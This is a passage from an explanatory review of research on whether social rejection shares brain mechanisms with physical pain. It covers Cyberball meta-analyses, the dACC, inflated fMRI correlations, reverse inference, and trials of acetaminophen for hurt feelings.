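Six areas passed this test, including the ventral anterior cingulate, the posterior insula and the posterior cingulate cortex, further back on the brain's inner surface. The dACC did not pass, even with a more lenient threshold. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng also found no reliable dACC activity when they analysed only the 20 studies, with 632 people, in which participants reported significantly more distress after exclusion. They ran this analysis because Cyberball may be too mild to cause much pain.

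They also counted the studies that reported a peak in the dACC, using a generous outline of the region from a standard brain atlas, and give the result as under 15%. Their detailed figures differ slightly. Fourteen studies reported a dACC peak, but six of these had no peak inside the outline, which leaves eight studies, or about 15%. Another four had a peak inside the outline but called the area something else, so counting by location alone gives 12 studies, or 23%.

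This method can miss a weak but real effect, because it ignores how close each study came to finding one. Suppose exclusion slightly raises dACC activity in most people, but a typical small study has only a one in six chance of detecting the increase. Most papers would then report no peak there, and the meta-analysis would treat them as if activity hadn't increased at all. Averaging the complete brain maps could reveal the effect, but researchers have not consistently shared them. The meta-analysis also can't show whether people with more dACC activity felt worse. Individual studies have tested this since 2003, with inconsistent results.

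Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng suspect a bias in the other direction, in which the fame of the 2003 result led researchers to look for activity in the dACC and overlook it elsewhere. Some teams that found no dACC activity in a whole-brain search then tested the region separately or lowered their threshold. The six studies with misplaced labels also suggest this bias.

The evidence for the ventral anterior cingulate is also somewhat uncertain. Activation appeared there in the 17 studies that alternated between short periods of inclusion and exclusion, but not in the 29 that used one long period of each, as Eisenberger and colleagues did.

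### Exclusion compared with watching

Several of the areas in the 2021 meta-analysis belong to the default network, a set of regions that are active when people think about themselves or about what others are thinking. These regions also tend to become less active when people concentrate on a task. The studies compared exclusion with inclusion, and excluded players have no ball to throw, so some of the apparent effect of exclusion could come from having less to do.

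Labek and Viviani (2024), in *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion*, examined this possibility by returning to the watching condition. They scanned 26 people who watched the game for two minutes, played for two minutes and were then excluded for about two minutes. They used arterial spin labelling, which measures blood flow directly and is well suited to states that last for minutes.

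Compared with play, exclusion increased blood flow in the ventral anterior cingulate and the inferior frontal gyrus, on the lower side of the frontal lobe. Both areas had appeared in the earlier meta-analyses. Exclusion had no effect in the dACC, even before correction for the number of places tested. But the same two areas were also more active during watching than during play. They were more active during exclusion than during watching, but the difference was significant only when Labek and Viviani limited the test to these two areas. So most of what looked like a response to exclusion also occurred in people who knew they were only watching.

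The absence of a dACC effect is weaker evidence because the sample of 26 people is small. Labek and Viviani estimate that their chance of detecting an effect ranged from 20% to nearly 100% depending on the region, and was lower towards the top of the brain. The dACC is higher up than the two areas they focused on.

A 2017 study, *Correlates of Social Exclusion in Social Anxiety Disorder*, made a similar comparison and got a different result. Both in people with social anxiety disorder and in a comparison group without it, the dACC was more active during open exclusion than during "implicit" exclusion, Eisenberger's term for watching a game that circumstances prevent someone from joining. This is better evidence for the pain theory than comparing exclusion with play, since the participants were idle in both conditions. However, Labek and Viviani cite a suggestion by Clemens and colleagues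 that excluded players stay ready to catch and throw, while spectators have no reason to. If so, preparing to move could explain some of the difference.

Some newer studies changed the design to address these problems. In *Frequency of bullying modulates amygdala response during social exclusion* (2026), participants watched, played and were excluded three times each in a mixed order, so exclusion no longer coincided with the end of the session. *The heart of social pain* (2025) kept exclusion last but added a shape-matching task to control for decisions and button presses. Participants may come to expect the repeated exclusion, but this may not matter much, since Jauch and colleagues found that warning people about exclusion hardly reduced their distress.

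### Pain or surprise

Even if exclusion activates the dACC, the cause might be surprise at suddenly no longer getting the ball. When the 2003 paper came out, many neuroscientists thought the dACC detected conflicts and errors, and the ventral part of the anterior cingulate dealt with emotion.

In 2006 Somerville and colleagues tried to separate surprise from rejection. Participants saw photographs of strangers, said whether they would like each one, and then learned whether that person liked them. There were four possible outcomes:

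| Participant's view of the stranger | Stranger's view of the participant | Rejection | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | Like | No | No |
| Like | Dislike | Yes | Yes |
| Dislike | Like | No | Yes |
| Dislike | Dislike | Yes | No |

Somerville's team treated a mismatch as a violated expectation. The dACC was more active after mismatches than after matches, while the ventral anterior cingulate was more active after acceptance than after rejection. This suggested that the dACC responds to surprise rather than to rejection specifically.

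Eisenberger replies that the categories are misleading. Half of the "rejection" outcomes were mutual dislike, which few people would mind, and half of the mismatches were cases where the participant liked someone who didn't like them back. If only this last outcome hurts, a response to pain could look like a response to mismatches. Somerville's team also didn't measure how people felt, and after 240 rounds participants may have stopped believing or caring about the verdicts.

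The point about categories doesn't fully explain the result, though. Suppose the dACC responds with a strength of 1 when a liked stranger dislikes the participant, and 0 in the other three cases. If all four outcomes are equally common, mismatches and rejections both average 0.5, while matches and acceptances both average 0. The dACC should therefore have responded to rejection as clearly as to mismatches, but it did not.

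A better objection is that liking someone is different from expecting them to like you back. A shy person may like most of the strangers but expect none of them to feel the same, so mutual liking would be the surprising outcome.

Eisenberger also cites a 2014 study by Cooper and colleagues, who scanned people as they learned which of their speed-dating partners wanted to see them again. People were least happy when someone they had chosen turned them down, and their dACC was more active in those cases than when neither person was interested. These were real rejections by people the participants had met, which is a big improvement on photographs. But the comparison doesn't separate pain from surprise, because only the first outcome is a mismatch between the two people's choices. A more informative comparison would have been between rejection by someone the participant had chosen and interest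 from someone they had turned down, since both are mismatches and only the first should hurt.

Kawamoto, Onoda and colleagues (2012), in *Is dorsal anterior cingulate cortex activation in response to social exclusion*, tested the surprise account with a version of Cyberball in which 22 students received 50%, 20% or 80% of the throws in short blocks. Receiving 80% is as far from a fair share as receiving 20%, so it should be equally surprising without being a rejection. The students rated it slightly more surprising than exclusion (4.4 out of 9 compared with 3.8), but they reported more social pain during exclusion (5.6 compared with 4.4).

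The dACC responded more to long runs of throws between the other players than to long runs of throws to the participant. This counts against surprise as the whole explanation, and Eisenberger presents it as evidence that the dACC reflects social pain. Kawamoto and colleagues found that dACC activity did not correlate with how much pain people reported or how surprised they were, and they conclude that the region detects exclusion but does not itself produce the pain. With 22 people, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and they used a lenient statistical threshold that did not correct for the number of brain locations tested. Participants also had to throw the ball each time they received it, so they were busier when included. The researchers modelled the button presses separately, but this may not remove every effect of that difference.

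Some of Eisenberger's other evidence comes from situations with little surprise. In two studies, people knew in advance that they would relive a romantic break-up in the scanner, and the dACC was still active when they did. In another, people who habitually expect rejection showed more dACC activity when they saw disapproving faces, although these faces should surprise them less than they surprise other people. They may pay closer attention to signs of rejection.

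Studies of brain damage more directly support a link between the dACC and pain. Eisenberger reports that damage to this region consistently makes physical pain less unpleasant, but in most studies does not change performance on tests of mental conflict. This is good evidence that the region contributes to the unpleasantness of physical pain. To extend the argument to rejection, researchers would need to show that people with such damage also mind exclusion less.

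A third possibility is that the dACC responds to salience, as the striatum may. *The salience of self, not social pain* (2018) argues for a version of this view. *On the relationship between the social brain, social connectedness, and wellbeing* (Kim and Sul, 2023) describes a study in which the dACC and anterior insula responded to both romantic acceptance and romantic rejection. A region that signalled only social pain should not have responded to acceptance.

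### An alarm that detects and distresses

Eisenberger now argues that surprise and distress are compatible explanations. A smoke alarm needs one part to detect smoke and another to make a noise, and the dACC might do both jobs, by noticing a threat to a relationship and then producing distress. But almost any result would fit this account. If dACC activity tracks distress, it reflects the production of distress, and if it tracks unexpected events without distress, as Kawamoto's results might suggest, it reflects the detection of a threat.

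The theory does make one distinctive prediction, which is that a rejection should set off the social alarm even when it is fully expected. A smoke alarm goes off when smoke reaches a fixed limit, whether or not anyone expected a fire. A social alarm would likewise respond to the gap between the acceptance people get and the acceptance they want, rather than what they expect. This prediction would fit Jauch and colleagues' results.

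Researchers could use Will and colleagues' self-esteem task to test whether the dACC signals surprise or acts as a social alarm, because the task records what people expect before each verdict. If the dACC signals surprise, it should respond about equally to unexpected likes and dislikes, and very little to a dislike the person had predicted. If it is a social alarm, it should respond to dislikes whether or not the person predicted them, and not to unexpected likes.

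## Two errors in reading brain scans

The 2003 Cyberball study based its case for social pain on the correlation between dACC activity and distress, and on the dACC's known role in physical pain. Critics found a widespread error in each argument. A correlation can look much stronger than it is if researchers report only the parts of the brain where it is strong. And activity in a region is weak evidence of pain if the region is often active when nobody is in pain.

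### Choosing the spots that correlate best

The 2003 study's correlation of 0.88 between dACC activity and distress is the first example in Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, which first circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Vul and his co-authors doubted such figures because noisy measurements limit how strongly two things can appear to correlate:

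expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A measure's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how well its results agree when researchers repeat it. The paper puts the reliability of personality and emotion questionnaires at no more than about 0.8, and that of fMRI at about 0.7. Even if brain activity and distress correlated perfectly, researchers should therefore expect to see a correlation of only about 0.75. A small study can exceed this limit by luck. If the true correlation were perfect, a study with 13 participants would have about a one in ten chance of finding 0.88 or more. But the team collected 274 significant correlations from 55 articles, and far too many exceeded the limit for luck to be a good explanation.

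They then asked the researchers how they had calculated the correlations, and got answers about 53 of the articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had calculated a separate correlation for each voxel, kept only the voxels whose correlation passed a threshold, and reported either the average or the highest correlation among those same voxels.

This procedure can produce a strong correlation between unrelated things. Vul and colleagues showed this by comparing the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten days. They kept only the stocks that matched best and got a correlation of −0.87. With so many stocks, some were bound to match the temperature by chance.

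Real correlations also come out too high. The 2003 study used a significance threshold of 0.005 for each voxel. With 13 participants, a correlation passes a two-sided test at that level only if it is above about 0.73 or below about -0.73. If the true correlation were 0.5, a voxel would have about a 12% chance of passing, and every voxel that did pass would show at least 0.73. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

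| Participants | Smallest correlation that passes | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.73 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.39 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | Nearly 100% |

A reported correlation of 0.88 is therefore a poor guide to how strong the true correlation is. It could still be good evidence that some correlation exists, provided the threshold was strict enough to rule out chance. In the 2003 study, Eisenberger's team also required at least 10 neighbouring voxels to pass together, and claimed that this reduced the risk of a false positive to less than one in a million per voxel. Vul and colleagues simulated scans of pure noise with the same settings and found a passing cluster nearly every time. If the brain filled only a tenth of the scanned space, noise would still produce one 60% of the time. They concluded that Eisenberger's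 team had misread a table made for single slices of the brain.

This weakens the 2003 result but doesn't disprove it. The cluster appeared in a region the researchers had chosen in advance, and noise is much less likely to produce a cluster in that one region than somewhere in the whole brain.

Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the voxels without looking at the distress ratings, for example by using the region's anatomical outline. They can also choose voxels using half of each person's scans and measure the correlation in the other half.

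### The reply from social neuroscientists

Matthew Lieberman, a co-author of the 2003 study, replied with Berkman and Wager in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that testing every voxel is a valid way to find regions that correlate with a trait. The test supports the conclusion, they said, and the correlation reported afterwards only describes the result. They also ran simulations in which noise alone rarely produced large correlations at typical sample sizes. They accepted that selected correlations are too high, but estimated the average excess at only about 0.12.

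They got this estimate by comparing the biased correlations in the survey with the unbiased ones. The comparison is unreliable because the two sets of correlations came from different studies of different things, and journals prefer significant results in both. The only direct check available at the time was a reanalysis by Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the variation explained from 66% to 31%.

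The claim that the correlations were only descriptive is also hard to reconcile with how researchers had used them. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, quote a 2005 paper in which Eisenberger, Lieberman and a colleague reported that dACC activity explained nearly five times as much variation in people's awareness of their own bodies as a personality questionnaire did (74% against 16%). The comparison was unfair because only the brain figure came from a biased selection.

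Vul's team also conceded that they had been wrong to call any particular correlation impossible, since a sample can produce any value up to 1, and that an early version of their graph had left out 54 correlations. They did not object to testing every voxel if researchers set the threshold properly, and said most of the studies had done so. But they pointed out that the studies with correlations of 0.8 or more had only 12 participants on average, so simulations with 18 understated the problem. Of the 78 correlations above their limit, 66 came from biased selections.

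By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that the published correlations were too high but still disagreed about how much this mattered. A correlation of 0.2 would be enough if the question is only whether the dACC has anything to do with distress. But such a weak correlation could have many mundane causes. For instance, distressed people might breathe differently, which changes the oxygen in their blood and therefore the fMRI signal.

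### Small samples

Small samples can exaggerate correlations even when researchers select brain regions without bias. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, considered a researcher who chooses ten regions in advance and tests 20 people. If the true correlation is 0.4 in every region, each region has only a 13% chance of reaching significance at the 0.005 level, and the significant correlations will average 0.69. This happens because, in a sample this small, only correlations that overestimate the true value can reach significance.

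Small samples can also make a widespread effect look local. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with activity in half the brain. A study of 20 people will probably find one or two spots with correlations of 0.75 or more, and the researchers may conclude that the trait depends on those spots alone. Yarkoni knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8. When one group of researchers repeated their own work, correlations between −0.63 and −0.84 in 14 people shrank to −0.28 in 53.

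Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used data from about 50,000 people to correlate brain structure and the connections between regions with measures such as cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. In the main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01 and the largest that replicated in new data was 0.16. In samples of 25, chance could move a correlation by 0.5 in either direction. With fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of significant results replicated.

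Most of these measures were of lasting traits, and most of the scans recorded people at rest. Distress about an exclusion that just happened in the scanner may correlate more strongly with brain activity. But Marek and colleagues also examined 86 comparisons between tasks in another data set, and the correlations with 39 behavioural measures were about as small.

Others have since argued that studies don't always need thousands of people. *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023) combined signals from across the brain to predict each person's score, then tested the predictions on people not used to build the model. This method, called cross-validation, removed the inflation. Between 75 and 500 people were enough for five of the six measures tested, which included age and several cognitive abilities. *Longer scans boost prediction and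 cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) found that longer scans also improve prediction.

Cross-validation can also expose exaggerated results at single voxels. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* (Goltermann, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.19 between body mass index and brain structure in 3,401 people, at the voxel where the relationship was strongest. In random samples of 25 from the same people, the correlation at that voxel ranged from −0.73 to 0.60. Even the strongest relationship began to predict anything about new people only when samples included at least 100 people, and weaker ones required about 400.

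Practice has improved only a little. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies linking psychological differences between people to the brain. Those that collected new data had a median of 80 participants, and about 83% of them were too small to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably. Only 5% of all the studies were preregistered, with plans recorded in advance, yet 96% reported at least one significant link. One of the few preregistered predictions to succeed was about social feedback. In a study of 79 people, criticism from a parent produced a stronger response in the subgenual anterior cingulate, part of the region's lower section, among those with depression.

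### Working backwards from a region to a feeling

Even if a large and careful study found that exclusion activates the dACC, concluding that exclusion is painful would require a reverse inference from the active region to the mental state. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that this inference is not deductively valid. Pain may activate the dACC, but other mental states may activate it too, just as a street can be wet when it hasn't rained.

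A reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes's theorem shows how much:

P(pain | active) = P(active | pain) × P(pain) / [P(active | pain) × P(pain) + P(active | no pain) × P(no pain)]

P(pain | active) is the probability that a task involves pain, given that the region is active. P(pain) is the prior, the probability we gave to pain before seeing the scan. Suppose the prior is 0.5, and the region is active in 80% of tasks that involve pain and 50% of tasks that don't. Then P(pain | active) is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.62, which is only slightly higher than the prior.

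The probability depends heavily on how often the region is active without pain. If that happened in only 10% of other tasks, the probability would rise to 89%. It also depends on the prior. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that exclusion involves pain would move to 29% with the original figures, and could reasonably remain unconvinced by a scan that persuaded a colleague with a higher prior.

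Poldrack used a database of published scans to test how strongly activity in Broca's area, which textbooks describe as a language region, implies language processing. Activity there raised the probability of language processing from a prior of 0.5 to only about 0.69.

### Is the dACC selective for pain?

In 2015 Lieberman and Eisenberger argued that the reverse inference works for the dACC because the region is selective for pain. They used Tal Yarkoni's tool Neurosynth, which collects the locations of brain activity from thousands of published articles, along with how often each article uses particular words. According to the review *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, they found that articles that used words such as "painful" reported dACC activity more consistently than other articles did. The same was not true of articles with words related to executive control, conflict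 or salience, the main rival explanations of what the dACC does.

Yarkoni objected that his own tool could not support this conclusion. Neurosynth's scores show how confident we can be that a word and a region are related at all, not how closely. A region could therefore score high for pain and low for conflict because of the number of studies or how consistently authors use each word. The lack of a significant link to conflict also does not show that there is no link. Lieberman and Eisenberger answered at length on Lieberman's blog, and Yarkoni restated his case in *Still not selective*.

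Tor Wager, who had defended social neuroscience alongside Lieberman in 2009, was among the critics this time. He and his colleagues went back to the database and identified each study's topic from its title and abstract instead of counting words. Among studies that reported dACC activity, 12% were about pain, compared with 19% about attention, 12% each about emotion and memory, and 8% about language.

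Lieberman and Eisenberger replied in 2016 that comparing probabilities requires fair priors. They had a point, because these percentages depend partly on how often researchers study each topic. In a database with 100 studies of pain and 400 of attention, the dACC might be active in 40 of the pain studies and 80 of the attention studies. An active dACC would then be twice as likely to come from a study of attention, but only because there are more of them. If pain and attention were equally likely beforehand, an active dACC would be twice as likely to come from a study of pain.

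But even this would not make the region selective in the ordinary sense. In the example, a fifth of the attention studies also find activation there. Activity in a region can be weak evidence that someone is in pain even if the region responds more often to pain than to anything else.

Claiming that the dACC is selective for pain also creates a problem for the theory of social pain. If rejection activates the dACC, then either rejection is a form of pain or the dACC responds to something besides pain. We can't determine which from a scan, or from a database, because someone first has to decide whether the database's rejection studies count as studies of pain. The largest meta-analysis of Cyberball found no reliable dACC activity, so for that game there may be no activation from which to infer pain.

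### Heartbreak and heat

A better approach is to expose the same people to both rejection and physical pain. In 2011 Ethan Kross and colleagues scanned 40 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. Participants looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about being rejected, or at one of a friend and thought about a good time together. In another part of the session they felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm.

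Rejection and heat both activated the dACC and the anterior insula. They also both activated the secondary somatosensory cortex and the posterior insula, which help register the physical sensation of pain and had rarely appeared in earlier studies of rejection. Kross and colleagues compared these locations with more than 500 published studies and calculated a probability of up to 88% that activity there indicated physical pain.

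This figure is far higher than the 12% for the dACC, partly because it concerns more specific locations. Inferring physical pain from activity in those locations is still a reverse inference, and they were also active during heartbreak, when there was no injury. Cyberball studies give some support to the overlap in the posterior insula, which was one of the six areas in the large meta-analysis. But the shared voxels could contain separate neurons for heartbreak and physical pain, as with praise and money in the striatum.

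In 2014 Choong-Wan Woo, Wager, Kross and others looked for differences within the shared regions. They used data from 60 people who had been through the same two kinds of experience, and trained one classifier to recognise painful heat and another to recognise rejection. The first distinguished heat from warmth 92% of the time, and the second distinguished the former partner from the friend 80% of the time. The researchers tested the classifiers on people whose scans they had not used in training, which avoids the selection problem in the 2003 study.

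Each classifier performed no better than chance on the other experience. Inside the dACC, the patterns for pain and rejection were uncorrelated. Woo and colleagues concluded that rejection does not use the brain's mechanisms for physical pain, even though the two activate many of the same brain regions.

These results seriously weaken the argument from overlap. If rejection and burns produced the same distress in the same neurons, a classifier trained on one should have had some success with the other, as the classifiers for money and praise did. The failure does not prove that the two responses are completely separate, because the classifiers could have missed a small set of shared neurons among many separate ones. Each classifier may also have relied on the most distinctive feature of its own task, such as the feeling of heat or the memory of a relationship. The experiment also tested only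 one kind of rejection and one kind of pain.

Sixty people are enough for this type of study, although far too few for most of the correlations Marek's team examined. Comparing the same person in two states removes the large, irrelevant differences between people's brains. Spisak and colleagues cite a brain pattern for physical pain that researchers developed with as few as 20 people and that worked very well in more than 600 others.

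### Which findings on social reward are affected

The main result of the studies of praise and money, that strong praise activates the striatum more than weak praise, comes from comparing each person with themselves and has appeared in several samples. Small studies are much better at detecting such differences than at detecting correlations across people. Yarkoni calculated that a study of 20 people has a 40% chance of detecting a large difference between two conditions at a strict threshold, but less than a 3% chance of detecting a correlation of equivalent size. Biased selection can still distort comparisons between conditions, as in the donation experiment.

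Claims about differences between people are weaker. The correlation of 0.40 between Facebook use and the response of the left nucleus accumbens came from 31 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. The correlation behind "interpersonal vulnerability" in the self-esteem task is probably inflated, because it came from a search for the best fit. When Spisak and colleagues fitted a brain model without cross-validation, they got a correlation of about 0.5 even after they had shuffled the scores to remove any real relationship. Vul's list of biased selections includes studies of the reward system in romantic love and humour, and a study of the striatum in social phobia.

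Nearly all of this work has a problem with reverse inference, which means inferring a mental state from brain activity. Researchers interpret activity in the striatum as reward, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a change in self-worth, and in the default network as a sign that excluded people are thinking about themselves. The striatum also responds to expected losses, so the probability of activity without reward, a term in Bayes's formula, is not small. Comparing praise of oneself with praise of someone else reduces this probability, though one's own name and face may also attract more attention.

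Poldrack (2008) recommends using reverse inferences to suggest further experiments. If activity in the striatum suggests that praise is a reward, researchers can test whether people will work or pay for it. If rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain, a drug that relieves one might also relieve the other.

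## Can a painkiller reduce hurt feelings?

Giving people a painkiller tests whether rejection and physical pain share brain mechanisms more directly than a brain scan does. A scan shows which regions are active while someone feels rejected, but a drug changes how the brain works, so researchers can see whether feelings change too. Researchers also randomly assign people to take the drug or a placebo (a dummy pill), so personality differences can't systematically explain the result.

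Most researchers have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) to test this. It acts mainly on the brain and spinal cord rather than at the site of an injury, but nobody is sure how. It may affect serotonin, the body's own opioids or several other systems. Even if it eases hurt feelings, it might do so through a different mechanism from the one that relieves pain.

### Three weeks of pills

DeWall, MacDonald and colleagues ran the first two experiments, reported in *Acetaminophen Reduces Social Pain* (2010). In one, 62 students took a pill on waking and another before bed for three weeks. Each pill contained 500 mg of acetaminophen for 30 of the students, and the other 32 took a placebo. Every evening the students rated how much various events, such as being teased, had hurt their feelings that day.

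Hurt feelings fell by 0.0081 points a day in the acetaminophen group, a small but significant decline. They rose by 0.0035 points a day in the placebo group, which was not significant. A significant change in only one group doesn't show that the groups differed. The two slopes differed by about 0.012 points a day, or 0.43 standard deviations, but this difference fell just short of significance.

On day 21 the acetaminophen group scored 0.38 points lower than the placebo group. It had already scored 0.14 points lower on day 1, before the drug had much time to work. That first gap was not statistically significant, but it equals more than a third of the final gap.

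The gap between the groups became significant on day 9. It grew by almost exactly the amount the two slopes predict, so the daily figures seem to come from straight lines fitted to each group. By day 9 the lines were far enough apart to pass the significance test, which doesn't show that the drug takes nine days to work.

It is also unclear why the effect should grow. The body removes half of a dose in about four hours, so only about an eighth of the morning pill would be left after twelve hours. DeWall and colleagues suggest that people who feel less hurt may also become better at putting a rejection in perspective, but they did not test this.

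### Less brain activity, the same distress

In the second experiment, 10 students took acetaminophen and 15 took a placebo, again for three weeks but at twice the daily dose. They then played Cyberball in a scanner. The acetaminophen group responded less to exclusion than the placebo group in both the dACC and the anterior insula, by about 0.9 standard deviations. DeWall and colleagues outlined both regions from anatomy alone, which avoids the biased selection that Vul's team criticised. But with groups this small, any difference below about 0.86 standard deviations would have missed significance, so the true differences are probably smaller than the reported ones.

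The two groups reported similar distress after exclusion, so the result doesn't support the claim that the drug reduced hurt feelings. But the drug could still have had a moderate effect, because the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

The first experiment did not measure brain activity, and the second found a change in brain activity but not in feelings. The scans are only weak evidence that the drug reduced pain, because activity in the dACC is not a reliable sign of pain. Neither experiment tested physical pain, so the researchers could not check whether the drug reduced the response to both kinds of pain in the same brain regions.

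### Later studies

Kozel (2016), in the dissertation *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Social Pain*, investigated why the drug had not changed reported distress. In 2019, Slavich and colleagues repeated the daily reports and also measured forgiveness. Hofman, Wieser and van der Veen (2021) studied reactions to strangers' judgments in *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses to social rejection*. Garrison, McDonald and colleagues (2021) recorded electrical activity from the scalp in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing, Cognitive Control*. Their tasks did not involve rejection.

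| Study | People | Acetaminophen dose | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeWall and colleagues, first experiment | 62 | 1,000 mg a day, three weeks | Daily hurt feelings | Lower by the end, but slopes not significantly different |
| DeWall and colleagues, second experiment | 25 | 2,000 mg a day, three weeks | Brain activity and distress after Cyberball | Less activity, similar distress |
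| Kozel | 125 | – | Threatened needs and mood after Cyberball | No overall effect |
| Slavich and colleagues | 42 | 1,000 mg a day, three weeks | Daily hurt feelings | Lower only in more forgiving people |
| Hofman and colleagues | 72 | 1,000 mg once | Heart rate, brain waves and predictions | Only predictions differed |
| Garrison and colleagues | 173 | 1,000 mg once | Brain waves during emotional pictures and feedback on a task | No effect |

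In Kozel's experiment, exclusion strongly threatened people's needs whether or not they had taken acetaminophen. In an exploratory analysis, the drug did help people who normally took it less than once a month. Regular users may have become less sensitive to it, but searching through subgroups often turns up an effect by chance when a study finds none overall.

In Slavich's study, 42 participants took acetaminophen, a placebo or no pill. Among highly forgiving people, hurt feelings fell by 18.5% with acetaminophen and by less than 1% with the placebo. "Highly forgiving" meant one standard deviation above average, which only two or three people in a group of 15 would normally reach. The researchers also did not assign people to be forgiving, so a related trait could explain the difference.

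In Hofman and colleagues' study, students sent in a photograph and believed that students at other universities had judged it. An hour after taking the drug or a placebo, they saw 120 faces, predicted whether each person had liked them and then saw the verdict. Half the verdicts were favourable. People's hearts slow briefly after an unexpected rejection, which the researchers treated as a sign of social pain. This slowing was about the same with the drug as with the placebo, and so was the P3, a brain wave that peaks about a third of a second after each verdict.

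The drug did seem to affect what people expected. Over the session, the placebo group's predictions of being liked fell to about 54%, close to the true rate, while the acetaminophen group's predictions hardly changed. Hofman and colleagues suggest that people normally learn from the pain of rejection to expect less approval, and that the drug weakened this learning.

This explanation has some problems. The researchers did not ask people how hurt they felt, and people whose hearts slowed more did not lower their expectations more. The placebo group also started out more optimistic, by a margin just short of statistical significance, so its expectations had more room to fall. The trial's entry in Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch research register, lists heart slowing as the main outcome and predictions as a secondary one. The entry contains no hypothesis about how the drug would change predictions,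 and Hofman and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

Other results may be unpublished. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effects of Acetaminophen on Hurt Feelings* describes a completed trial at the University of Toronto in which 60 students took either 2,000 mg of acetaminophen a day or cornstarch, but it gives no results. When trials that find no effect go unpublished, the published ones look more convincing than they should.

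### Do all the studies agree?

*Social pain* (Brooks, Cordero and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 randomised trials of ways to reduce social pain. It reports that acetaminophen reduced social pain in every study that tested it. The review included three acetaminophen papers, by DeWall, Slavich and Hofman, and none supports such a simple conclusion.

For the 2010 paper, Brooks and colleagues report the two slopes but not the test that compared them, and the brain results but not the similar levels of distress. They correctly report in their results that Slavich's effect appeared only in highly forgiving people, but later write that acetaminophen alone reduced social pain. They count Hofman's study as favourable because of the predictions, although its main measure showed no effect. They also list a depression questionnaire as its outcome, but Hofman's team used the questionnaire to check that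 depression did not explain the results.

Brooks and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, because the trials reported their data too differently. Their review also does not include Kozel's dissertation, which reports the largest of these experiments to measure how people felt after exclusion.

Two of the other trials they describe suggest how acetaminophen could appear to work without relieving pain. In one, 40 people who had recently been through a break-up used a saltwater nasal spray. The researchers told half that it was a strong painkiller that also eased emotional distress, and told the rest that it made brain scans clearer. Negative feelings improved more in those told it was a painkiller, by about one standard deviation. In the other, excluded Cyberball players felt 0.77 standard deviations less hurt if they had taken a placebo, even though they knew it was one. Both effects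 are larger than the 0.43 difference between DeWall's slopes. Participants in a drug trial who can tell which pill they have taken may therefore feel better simply because they expect to.

In another trial, 71 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, took one of two drugs. Their physical pain improved, but their sense that others dismissed their illness did not. This seems to be weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because a drug can't make a patient's relatives or doctors more sympathetic, and someone could report being dismissed just as often while minding it less.

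### Does the drug dull all feelings?

Acetaminophen might reduce hurt feelings by making every emotion a little weaker. Durso, Luttrell and Way tested this in the 2014 manuscript of *Over-the-Counter Relief from Pains and Pleasures Alike*. They gave people 1,000 mg of acetaminophen or a placebo and showed them 40 pictures an hour later. The 77 people in the analysis rated each picture from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

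| Pictures | Placebo | Acetaminophen | Reduction in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unpleasant | −3.74 | −3.25 | 13% |
| Extremely pleasant | +3.21 | +2.58 | 20% |

Ratings of neutral pictures did not differ. The researchers ran a second study with 85 people to check whether the drug just made people avoid the ends of a scale. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Acetaminophen May Reduce Both Pain and Pleasure*, the drug again weakened reactions to good and bad pictures, but it did not change people's estimates of how much blue the pictures contained.

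The drug may also weaken people's reactions to what happens to others. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, asked 114 students to read about happy events, including an accepted marriage proposal and a father telling his daughter he was proud of her. Those who had taken acetaminophen felt about two-thirds of a standard deviation less pleasure for the characters. They did not rate the events as significantly less positive, or the characters as significantly less pleased. In earlier work that included the same students, the team had found that the drug reduced empathy for other people's pain.

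About 62% of the students correctly guessed which drink they had been given, more than the 50% expected by chance. Adjusting for these guesses barely changed the results. The evidence for empathy is also mixed. In *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, a conference presentation, the two groups did not differ overall, though men who took the drug saw less pain in pictures than men who took a placebo.

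DeWall and colleagues could have missed weaker reactions to good events, because they asked students how happy and content they had felt overall, not how strongly they had reacted to particular events. They thought they had ruled out a general effect because the students' daily positive feelings did not change. But Mischkowski and colleagues also found no change in general mood, even though the same people took less pleasure in good news.

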